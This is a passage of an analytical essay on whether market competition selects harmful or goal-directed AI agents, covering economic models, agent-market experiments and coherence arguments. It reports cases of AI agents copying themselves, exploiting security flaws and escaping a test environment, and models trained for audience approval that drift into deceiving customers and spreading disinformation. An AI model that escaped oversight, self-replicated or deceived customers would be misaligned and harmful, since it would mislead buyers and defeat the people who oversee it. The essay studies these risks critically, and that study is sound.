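Commercial competition doesn't have to erode safety either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became much safer, partly because passengers and regulators punished airlines for accidents. Pan Am went bankrupt after the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed its security failures and led to expensive settlements. The comparison is fair for faults that buyers can see and trace, such as those behind a plane crash, but a customer may never find out that a refund agent has talked them out of 40 dollars. Boudry and Friederich themselves accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses and engineers understand it less well.

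Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think breeding is less reassuring than it sounds. Farmers select cows for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easy the cows are to control, but developers select for intelligence, and people can control animals because they are more intelligent. When model weights are public, many users also select which versions spread. A developer may favor docile models, and a social media platform may then favor the versions that keep people scrolling.

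In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This is a weak comparison, because a chess program can only move pieces, while a company may give an agent access to its email and bank accounts. Boudry's better argument is that many different users select AI. Thousands of breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, and there is no obvious reason why many users with different tastes should all favor power-seeking AI. When users do favor something harmful, Boudry compares it to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. This comparison blames people seeking profit for the harm, but it does little to address the worry that markets will select harmful AI.

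In a later exchange, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) stresses that developers of complex systems can judge only outward behavior, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. The address-leaking prompt is a small example. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes the point but notes that dog breeders succeeded for millennia without knowing genetics. Boudry also denies that language models deceive in the way animals do, because a model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

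This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's earlier essay, which argues that AI companies respond to deceptive models by retraining them and selecting against deception in later releases. If so, a model's influence on its successors does depend on whether it fools people, and companies can act only on the deception they catch. Whether undetected deception would become more common depends on how good the tests are and how much the deception helps sales.

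Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves without supervision would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws to do so. A reader responded to Boudry with a 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. For evolution to occur, escaped agents would also have to make copies that last, vary and make further copies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for regulators to have measurable thresholds for this, and for assessments that cover both the model and the whole system around it.

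For commercial agents, Darwin's intermediate category, unconscious selection, is more useful than either extreme. In unconscious selection, people favor certain animals without setting out to change the breed. Similarly, the shoe shop picks the agent that closes the most requests, without considering how it does so. The market selection hypothesis has always relied on this kind of choice. Customers chose which chairs to buy, and the workshops' pricing rules spread or disappeared as a side effect. So even if Boudry and Friederich are right that the market breeds AI agents and that breeding doesn't generally favor selfishness, companies can still end up with traits that nobody chose. Hadfield and Koh mention an extreme case, a model by Ely and Szentes in which buyers can't reliably tell good machines from ones that mainly make more machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

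### Training comes before selection

The market may force a company with a charitable mission to close, and if the company survives, its staff gradually learn what brings in money. Twenty years later, it may still refuse to flagrantly violate its mission, but otherwise choose whatever makes the most money. People who sincerely think of themselves as good often behave similarly, but pursue status or comfort instead of money.

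An AI agent has a similar history, except that most of the learning usually happens before it reaches a customer. Training corresponds to the staff's slow education, and it is adaptation because it adjusts one network step by step. The developer's choice among finished models corresponds to the market. *What Does AI Want?* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures." This is slightly overstated, since developers retire whole models and shops cancel whole products. But customers can only choose among agents that training has already shaped, and a developer that foresees a complaint can train away the behavior that would cause it before anyone buys the product.

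Rewarding a result does not necessarily produce an agent that pursues that result. Evolution favored reproduction and produced animals that want food, warmth and sex. A vendor that rewards closed requests may get an agent that pursues something that usually accompanies closing them, such as ending conversations quickly.

Markets reward whatever buyers want, which is not always the pursuit of money, and a growing market has room for many kinds of agent. Agents also change the market they compete in. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to redesign their pages to influence shopping agents, and note that some companies already tailor their content to language models. An agent that read the old pages very well may be easy to mislead with the new ones.

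### Whether careful companies fall behind

Some AI safety researchers worry about competition among AI agents that each do roughly what their owners ask. For example, a company's board might meet its automated manager once a week to review decisions. A rival drops these meetings and starts closing deals in minutes. The board then tells its own manager to stop waiting for approval, although it would rather both companies had kept the meetings. After many such steps, companies that pursue growth for its own sake could control most of the economy, and their boards would no longer understand what the companies are doing.

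Others reply that a company run for people's benefit can be just as productive, because it can automate as fully and invest as much as its rivals, and differ only in how it eventually uses the money. Looking after people might slightly reduce its returns. Suppose a careful group of companies and a heedless group start with equal capital. If the careful group grows by 9% a year because it spends a little on human welfare, and the heedless group grows by 10%, the heedless group needs about 240 years to own 90% of the total. If dropping the meetings lets the heedless group grow by 20% a year while the careful group grows by 10%, it needs only about 25 years.

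The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a company gains by being careless. The worried side adds that investors who care about people might still put their savings into the faster companies, planning to do good with the proceeds, and so help those companies take over. But this doesn't explain why those companies were faster in the first place. They must gain something by skipping oversight, or be willing to run agents that others consider unsafe. An unsupervised agent can also lose a lot of money quickly. If the gain is large, a careful board can't solve the problem alone. A rule requiring every company to hold the meetings would solve it, because the rival's agent would have to wait too.

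## Which traits markets select in AI agents

Researchers have begun to build small markets in which AI agents compete for money, can go bankrupt, and can leave copies of themselves. These markets show which traits spread under a given payment rule. None directly measures goal coherence, which would require moving successful agents into unfamiliar situations and checking whether their aims stayed the same.

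### Agents that bid for the next turn

A market's effect is easiest to predict when it rewards the trait people want. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built economies of agents that solve problems together, one step at a time. The agents in each economy share one language model but differ in their prompts and bids. Agents that judge they can help with the next step offer their bids, and the highest bidder acts.

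The agent that wins a turn pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Suppose a planner has split a math problem into parts, and a calculator wins the next turn with a bid of 8 credits. The planner receives the 8 credits. If a checker then pays the calculator 10 credits for the following turn, the calculator makes a profit of 2 credits. The agent that acts last collects a reward if the answer is right. An early agent therefore profits only if it leaves the problem in a state where others will pay to continue.

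Agents also pay rent, and those whose balance falls below zero leave. The language model then writes new agents, either by varying the richest agent's prompt or by correcting a bankrupt agent's prompt. A new agent's first bid is slightly higher than its rivals' bids, so it always gets a trial, and it keeps that bid for as long as it stays in the market.

Theorem 1 describes where these bids end up. Let V* be the most that any possible agent could earn on average from a certain kind of turn, including what the next agent pays. Let ε be the largest amount by which newcomers outbid their rivals. In the long run, the highest bid β among the agents that survive and keep winning that turn satisfies

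V* − ε ≤ β ≤ V*

An agent that bids more for the turn than it earns from it loses money on average and eventually goes bankrupt. If all the bids are too low, a good newcomer can outbid everyone and still make a profit, so it has some chance of surviving forever. If the turn is worth 10 credits and newcomers outbid the highest bidder by up to half a credit, the highest surviving bid ends up between 9.50 and 10. The price ends up roughly right even though no agent works out what the turn is worth or changes its bid.

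The theorem assumes that the same kind of turn keeps coming up, that each agent's average payoff from it stays constant, and that a nearly ideal agent has some chance of appearing whenever bids are too low. Luo and Winter needed much the same conditions for firms. A constant payoff is a strong assumption here, because part of the payoff is the next agent's bid, which changes whenever the next agent goes bankrupt or a new one outbids it.

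The theorem also does not rule out the survival of an agent that does harm while covering its costs. Qi and colleagues show that "malicious" agents go bankrupt, but they use the word for agents that bid more than they earn. When agents collude, payments between them cancel out, so selection acts on the cartel as a whole, which can survive if it makes money from outsiders.

On competition math problems, agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. The average run reached 43.9%, which is lower than the 51.9% the same model scores working alone with no limit on the length of its answers. On financial research questions, the average run scored 52.5%, compared with 45% for a single agent with all the tools. That average fell to 48% without the auction, 33.5% without copies of successful agents, and 26% without corrected versions of failed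 ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from a language model looking at failures and fixing them, which is closer to adaptation than to selection among random variants.

Qi and colleagues also added a generalist to the financial economy, an agent that could use all four tools while each of the others could use one. The number of generalists rose briefly and then fell back to one, while some kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. This market paid for one useful step at a time, so an agent could prosper without a goal beyond its own step.

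### Copying the richest agent

In most markets, customers have to judge the work themselves, without the answer key that the math economy had. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) set up a market of 25 agents, one for each combination of five language models and five skills, such as data science. Each agent hands out its own tasks and bids for other agents' tasks. The customer must pay at least half of the agreed price and decides whether to pay the rest after seeing the work. Every six rounds, the poorest agent leaves and a copy of the richest joins.

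The value of a completed task minus its computing cost was 1.58 times as high as when agents did their own tasks. Customers still underpaid for 14% of adequate work. Among tasks that scored above zero but below half marks, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16.

Agents that paid more fully as customers tended to end up richer, with a correlation of 0.44. Liu and colleagues conclude that the market eventually marginalizes bad payers, but this goes further than the evidence. The correlation leaves about four fifths of the variation in wealth unexplained, and it would also arise if the more capable models happened to pay better. Selection also had little time to take effect, because a 24-round experiment allows at most four replacements.

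Liu and colleagues then tried "fierce selection", which replaced three agents every three rounds. Quality and wealth both fell sharply. The experiment doesn't separate two possible reasons for this. One is that agents had no time to build relationships and reputations. The other is that each combination of model and skill started with a single agent, so every removal could take away a skill that the other agents needed.

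Skill at competing does increase an agent's share of such markets. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that agents with a purpose-built scaffold (software that structures how a model makes decisions) won 1.5 times the market share of agents with standard prompts. But an early start can matter as much as ability. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026), ten simulated users chose among language models for factual questions and shifted their preferences according to whether the answers were right. Qwen3, the most accurate model, got 58% of the later questions when it was available from the start, but 36% when it arrived halfway through. When Qwen3 arrived late, DeepSeek V3.2 got 11.6% of the questions and Llama 3.3 got 5.6%, although their benchmark scores were almost identical. Llama also got fewer questions than GPT-OSS,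 which had about half its score.

With only ten users, some of these differences are surely due to luck. But the effects of luck can last in a market like this, because a user who gets a few wrong answers from a model early on may stop asking it.

### A market that charges by the word

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test of selection so far. Each population has 20 agents, which all run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent gets the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

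Agents start with 1,000 units of currency and earn 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent pays 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. An agent whose balance falls below zero leaves the market. The software replaces it by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and asking Claude to rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

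To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the accuracy market and write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market. The average agent met neither standard in the first round, and at that rate of loss it would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds.

In a neutral condition without money, two randomly chosen agents left each round, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced them. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

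| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Each market produced the trait it rewarded, but the token market also lost most of its accuracy, which nobody had penalized. Claude had no hidden scratchpad in this experiment, so it could do long multiplication only by writing out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token count and accuracy was 0.82. It was almost as high in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so it comes from how the model works and not from either market. Selection for short answers therefore reduced accuracy indirectly, as a correlated trait.

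The neutral condition matters because rewriting a prompt can change behavior even without selection. Accuracy in that condition rose by 29 percentage points. In a single test, a change this consistent would arise by chance about 4% of the time, but Pilgrim and colleagues ran twelve tests, and adjusting for that raised the figure to 11.7%, which is not statistically significant. Rewriting may still have an effect, because ten runs could easily miss a real one. For example, Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate.

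For this reason, comparing the final rounds of the three conditions is better than comparing the first and last rounds of one market. Accuracy in the accuracy market ended at 94%, significantly above the 67% in the neutral condition. In the token market, accuracy and token use both ended significantly below their neutral levels. Token use in the accuracy market ended at 443, against 383 in the neutral condition, but this gap could well be chance, so Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute the rise in token use to selection.

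The agents could not have planned any of this. They didn't know the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, got no feedback, and had no memory of earlier rounds. The copy of Claude that rewrote the prompts didn't know the payment rule either. Alchian's travelers were in much the same position, since the location of the gasoline stations determined which of them got through.

Selection was strictest in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. But an average of 160 tokens means a loss of 60 units a round, so selection was probably still incomplete.

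The setup is artificial in one respect, because a real customer would soon stop paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. It better represents work that nobody checks. Pilgrim and colleagues also used only one language model, and other models may link traits differently. They describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents played a game about sharing resources and the more successful half of each generation survived. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those built on GPT-4o. That experiment had no neutral condition, so the difference may come from how each model writes new strategies rather than from selection.

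The prompts that evolved in the token market include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". They prescribe a habit and don't mention cost. If the market started to fine wrong answers, these agents would stay silent until they went bankrupt, much as the full-cost workshop kept its formula when the rent rose. One prompt from the accuracy market reads "Accuracy always takes precedence over speed", which is a general priority rather than a habit. An agent with that prompt might also answer customer complaints carefully, but Pilgrim and colleagues tested only arithmetic.

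### Training models to please an audience

Pilgrim and colleagues' markets changed the population without changing any individual agent. A developer can also apply market pressure to one model through training, which is adaptation. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models to imitate the winning messages and, in a variant called text feedback, also to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

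The table shows the results for text feedback. The last column gives the share of messages that GPT-4o classified as misrepresenting the product or spreading disinformation.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
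| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, despite instructions to stay truthful. The relative increases are large because the starting rates were low. For example, the reported 189% rise in disinformation was an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts.

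Popularity and deception also didn't always rise together. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won only slightly more often. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by demographic facts such as age and income, populism and misrepresentation still increased by almost a fifth on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

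In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated customers never receive the case, so they can't return it or warn others. El and Zou also tested the pitches on real people, who preferred those of the trained Llama model 56% of the time. This shows that the appeal carries over to humans, but these people didn't receive the product either. A seller who expects repeat customers has a reason to avoid such claims, but the training doesn't reproduce that reason.

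A model trained this way can produce the false claims without any aim of persuading people, because imitating winning messages is enough. *Evolving Deception* (2026) gives more reason to suspect a motive. Its agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions while competing. They drifted toward deceiving clients and produced rationalizations for it, although nobody had prompted them to deceive. Because these agents could reflect on the competition, their deception could have been strategic, which isn't a possible explanation for the silent calculators.

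### Machines that make machines

In the token market, nobody put a price on accuracy. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that when the harmful trait is self-promotion, a market can fail badly to control it even if buyers do price it, though imperfectly.

In the model, machines use electricity to produce output, which can become either consumption goods or new machines. Each machine's software contains a number h. The machine first makes h copies of itself, including the software, and turns the rest of its output into consumption goods. Firms decide how much electricity a machine gets but cannot change h.

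Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and H machines produce 400H/(H + 100) units of output before they wear out. With 100 machines, output is 200. Half of it replaces the machines and people consume the other half, which is the most they can consume. Each machine has an h of 1. With 300 machines, output is 300, and all of it goes to replacing the machines, so people consume nothing.

Now suppose that a copying error produces some machines with an h of 1.1. Each makes 1.1 copies of itself but only 0.9 units of goods. If nobody can tell them apart from the ordinary machines, they get the same electricity and their number grows by 10% a period. Starting from one machine in a thousand, they become as numerous as the ordinary machines after about 73 periods, and consumption has by then fallen from 100 to 57.

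Theorem 1 shows that the market can prevent this if buyers can read the software. Let a machine cost 1 if its h is at most 1, and nothing if its h is higher. An ordinary machine then produces goods worth 1 and a copy worth 1, which exactly covers 1 for the machine and 1 for electricity. The greedy machine is free, but it produces goods worth 0.9 and copies worth nothing. This doesn't cover its electricity, so its owner leaves it unplugged.

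Transparency makes control possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the theorem shows only that such prices exist. The economy could be equally efficient if every machine sold for 1, but then owners would willingly sell the greedy machine's extra copies, and it would spread. Nobody normally trades greedy machines, so there are no trades to set their price in advance.

Theorem 3 covers the more realistic case where buyers see only a noisy signal, equal to the number of copies a machine's maker produced plus a random error between −a and a. Ordinary machines make one copy, so a signal above 1 + a must come from a greedy one. Ely and Szentes assume the worst case for the greedy machine, in which all its copies are lost whenever its signal gives it away. The average number of copies that survive is then

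h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. Equation 9 gives the effect of a small increase in h:

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

Here g is the probability density of the error. The first term is the gain from making more copies, and the second is the loss from a higher risk of exposure. When h is barely above 1, only an error very close to the maximum exposes the machine. Ely and Szentes assume the density is continuous, so it falls to zero at the maximum. The gain is then close to 1 and the loss close to 0, so a slightly greedy machine outgrows the ordinary ones.

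For example, let a be 0.1 and let errors become steadily less likely as they get larger, reaching zero probability at 0.1.

| Copies made | Chance of exposure | Average surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.03 | 4.5% | 0.984 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |

The market eliminates the greediest machines but not the least greedy one. Ely and Szentes prove that, however accurate the signal is, the only stable outcome is for machines to produce only machines.

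### How far the machine model applies

The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. In the example, the fastest-growing greedy machines gain about 0.5% a period, so they take about 1,400 periods to go from one in a thousand to half of the population. If monitoring gave a signal ten times as accurate, they would gain only 0.005% a period and take about 138,000 periods. If a period is a month, the more accurate signal lengthens the time from a little over a century to about 11,500 years.

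The conclusion also depends on extreme errors being very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1.01 copies would have a 5% chance of being exposed, and its line would shrink. The assumption is reasonable because large measurement errors are usually rarer than small ones, but someone designing a test for machines could choose a different error distribution.

A regulator could also help. In the table's example, scrapping every machine with a signal above 1.09 instead of 1.10 would eliminate about 0.5% of the ordinary machines, but the slightly greedy ones would lose enough copies to fall behind. No individual buyer has a reason to apply this rule, because almost every machine with such a signal is ordinary. The model has no regulator who could impose it on everyone.

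Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests other changes. If costs rose as machines multiplied, greedy machines would find it harder to keep reproducing, and they might spread at the expense of other machines instead of people. The post also proposes contracts that reward machines for good behavior, but a machine in this model has a fixed h and wouldn't respond to a reward.

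The largest difference between the model and present-day AI is that people in the model can unplug machines but cannot redesign them. A real developer that finds a fault can retrain or replace its AI, and a trait that gains 0.5% a period leaves plenty of time for that. But replacement works only if the new version doesn't inherit the fault. Ely and Szentes intend their self-copying machines as a simplified picture of AI that helps train more AI, and a successor that learns from its predecessor's output could inherit faults that nobody has noticed.

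Mutations in the model are also random copying errors, whereas developers make most changes to AI agents on purpose. Even automatic rewriting may favor some changes over others, as results from the neutral condition tentatively suggest. Developers can steer agents away from self-promotion if they check for it, but those who look only at sales may steer agents toward it if self-promoting agents also sell well.

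The machines in this model have no goals. Each greedy machine only follows a number in its software that a copying error happened to raise, though someone who watched these machines take over the economy might conclude that they wanted to reproduce.

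## Whether profitable behavior shows that an agent has coherent goals

We know the greedy machines have no goals only because Ely and Szentes specified how they work. A buyer of a real AI agent has to infer its goals from its behavior. A long record of profit suggests that the agent behaved consistently in the conditions where customers used it, but something other than a stable goal could have produced that record.

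### Losing three dollars a lap

The usual reason for expecting an agent to have coherent goals is that others can exploit an agent that lacks them. Suppose an agent buys cloud storage for a company and can swap between three contracts. It prefers the second to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third, and it will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. If it starts with the first contract, a broker who notices these preferences can sell it the second, then the third, then the first again. The agent then holds the contract it started with and has lost $3. It will accept the same offers again, so if the broker repeats the cycle every minute, the agent loses $4,320 a day.

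The AI researcher Steve Omohundro used this reasoning in 2008 to predict how advanced AI would behave. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he defines exploitation as a loss of resources "with no compensating benefit" by the system's own values, and gives circular preferences as the simplest weakness that allows it. On this view, an agent can avoid exploitation only by acting as if it maximized expected utility. That means acting as if it gave every outcome a desirability score and a probability, then chose the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. Such scores rule out circular preferences, because any outcome in the cycle would need a score higher than its own.

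A market could enforce consistent preferences without anyone designing it to, because companies would drop agents that kept losing money to brokers. But it would enforce less than Omohundro concluded. An agent with circular preferences loses nothing unless a broker notices the cycle, and even then the company can limit the agent to one swap a month. Its preferences would still be circular, but they would cost at most $12 a year, which is too little to justify replacing a useful agent. Even a consistent agent may maximize something other than profit, and the agents that last longest may not have the highest expected profit.

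### A goal can be a compact set of instructions

Exploitation only gives a reason to remove inconsistencies. The variety of an agent's work gives a more direct reason to expect a goal.

Suppose a purchasing agent handles orders that differ in twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether delivery costs extra. An agent that stored the right decision for every combination would need over a million entries. An agent that stored the goal of minimizing total cost would need only about twenty more numbers, one for the amount each feature adds to the bill. It could also handle combinations it had never seen. If suppliers introduced another kind of charge, it would need one more number, while the first agent's table would double. So if companies keep the agents that do well on many varied tasks, and the agents have limited room to store separate answers, the survivors may well be agents that plan toward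 a stored goal.

This is a good argument, but it doesn't show which goal the agent stores. If delivery charges have always been small, "lowest list price" fits the agent's record almost as well as "lowest total cost" and is simpler.

The agent may also not need to store a goal. A vendor that sells one agent to a thousand companies needs it to save money for one customer and time for another. The cheapest design may be to store the ability to plan and take the goal from each customer's instructions. Such an agent would pursue goals well within each job but keep none of them afterwards. One could call obedience its lasting goal, although a record of following clear instructions is weak evidence of what the agent does when instructions conflict or run out.

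### Any behavior maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behavior. As Fernandez summarizes the argument in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, any behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so a system isn't goal-directed just because its behavior maximizes a utility function.

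Whatever an agent did, it maximized the utility function that assigns 1 to its exact history of behavior and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* therefore concludes that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence.

Even an agent that loses $3 each time it swaps its way through a cycle of contracts and back to the first can count as having coherent goals, because it may value the swaps themselves. People pay for carousel rides that end where they started, and nobody thinks the carousel's owner is exploiting them. To call the agent's behavior a mistake, we have to assume that it cares about which contract it holds and not about swapping. We therefore can't use the exploitation argument to learn about the agent's goals without first assuming something about them.

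Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore the connection is to count only goals that are much simpler than the behavior they explain. The goal of lowest total cost predicts a million purchasing decisions from about twenty numbers, while the goal of doing exactly what the agent did takes as long to state as the record of its decisions and predicts nothing about the next order. One can test for a simple goal by inferring it from some of an agent's decisions and checking whether it predicts the others. This is an improvement, but the other decisions have to come from different conditions. The lamp makers that always added 25% to cost would have passed the test for as long as buyers' sensitivity to price stayed the same.

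Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments imply a force toward goal-directed behavior, even if they don't prove that a system will become goal-directed. Grace calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. The claim is plausible for an agent that can inspect its own decisions. If it cares about its company's money and notices that it is paying for circular swaps, it has a reason to stop. But an agent with no such concern has no reason to change, so the force makes existing goals more consistent and doesn't create them.

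### Avoiding exploitation without a utility function

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes a different step. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems said to show that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one worse than another available strategy, unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley argues that no such theorems exist. The famous theorems in this area, such as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, show that preferences meeting certain conditions can be represented by expected utility, but not that an agent loses anything by violating those conditions.

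Completeness is the condition that matters most here. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent that rents warehouses prefers the North warehouse at $1,000 a month to the same warehouse at $1,050. The South warehouse is closer to customers but smaller, and the agent has no preference between South and North at either price. It can't be indifferent in both comparisons, because if South were exactly as good as North at $1,000, it would be better than North at $1,050. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete, and no set of utility numbers fits them, although they contain no cycle.

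A broker might try to exploit the gap by moving the agent from North at $1,000 to South, and then from South back to North at $1,050. The agent has no objection to either swap, but together they cost it $50 a month. It can prevent this by adding a rule that it never accepts an option worse than one it has already given up. The agent may then move to South but will refuse to return to North at the higher price, so it avoids the loss even though it still has no utility function.

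The rule depends on the agent remembering past offers. If one copy of the agent makes the first swap and another copy makes the second without knowing about the first, the company still loses $50 a month. But the copies can share a record of past offers, which is much easier than giving them complete preferences.

A better reply is that gaps in an agent's preferences can lose it money even when nobody exploits them. Suppose the agent can save $100 by accepting one delivery a day later, and can separately pay $50 to get another delivery three days sooner. An agent that has no view about trading time for money, and keeps its current arrangement whenever it has no preference, will refuse both. Accepting both would have saved it $50 and two days overall. It could capture such gains regularly by adopting a fixed exchange rate between dollars and days, which would fill the gap. Competition could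 therefore push agents toward complete preferences about the trade-offs they face often, but not about trade-offs that never come up in their work.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also works through the argument from exploitation to expected utility and concludes that it fails.

### What buyers pay for

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists economic value first among the reasons people give for expecting superhuman AI to be goal-directed. Grace then questions whether economic pressure favors the kind of goal-directedness that implies "a zealous drive to control the universe". Both the strength of the pressure toward goals and the level at which goals become dangerous are unknown.

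Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the risk argument avoids them. They may be right about risk, since an agent can do serious damage without a zealous drive, but their reply doesn't help anyone infer an agent's goals from its sales.

Many buyers would prefer an obedient agent to a zealous one. Suppose a company spends $5 million a year on supplies. One agent pursues savings however it can and saves 4%, or $200,000. Another asks before doing anything unusual and saves 3%, or $150,000. If the first agent also has a 5% chance each year of breaking an agreement at a cost of $2 million, its expected benefit falls to $100,000, and the obedient agent is the better purchase. But 95% of the first agent's buyers will see nothing go wrong in their first year.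 They will see that it saved more, and may recommend it. Markets therefore favor obedient agents only to the extent that buyers learn about rare failures.

The political theorists Debra Satz and John Ferejohn raised a more basic problem in 1994. According to Protevi's (2016) summary in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, they hold that rational choice theory need not be about the beliefs and preferences in people's heads, although most philosophers read it that way. In some settings, the environment explains the behavior. An economist attributes interests to whoever occupies a certain position, and the resulting predictions hold because the position strongly constrains what its occupant can do.

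If a vendor gets paid for each request its refund agent closes, we can predict how the agent will behave. We attribute an interest in closing requests to any agent in that position, because the vendor will replace one that leaves too many open. The prediction works equally well if the agent wants to close requests, wants to please customers or follows a script. A successful prediction therefore gives us little evidence about which of these is true, and anyone who moves the agent to a different job needs to know that.

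Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, argues that selection explanations can be valuable because they can show why a pattern is resilient, even if they don't show how it arose. For example, if a refund agent starts leaving requests open, the vendor replaces it with another, and requests get closed again. But this resilience depends on the vendor's contract and monitoring, which don't come with the agent when it is moved to another company.

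### Models that choose consistently

Researchers can ask language models about their preferences directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to name the one they preferred. The researchers asked in both orders and many times over, then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with standard deviation σ:

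P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability. If x averages 1.0, y averages 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model chooses x 76% of the time.

This equation fit the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of sets. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of the possible results. This counts against the idea that language models' preferences are random. But when Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

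GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later fit poorly with the exploitation argument. They closely followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do, and this pattern became clearer in larger models. Suppose an agent values a dollar in n months at 1/(1 + 0.1n) dollars. It will take $1,000 now over $1,150 in two months, but it prefers $1,150 in fourteen months to $1,000 in twelve. If it applies the same curve again a year later, it will want to switch to the $1,000, and someone could charge it for both decisions. The larger models' choices were more consistent within one set of questions, but they followed a pattern that is inconsistent over time.

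The opinions collected in these experiments also have no consequences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that people's and models' stated preferences often differ from their actions, and examines how the method of asking affects the gap. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than stated preferences did.

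Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whichever tasks they chose. More capable models had fewer preference cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. When the models chose among questions to answer, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. Some of this correlation came from weaker models that tended to choose options by their position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks, and the latter could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, since a model that chooses by position is also inconsistent.

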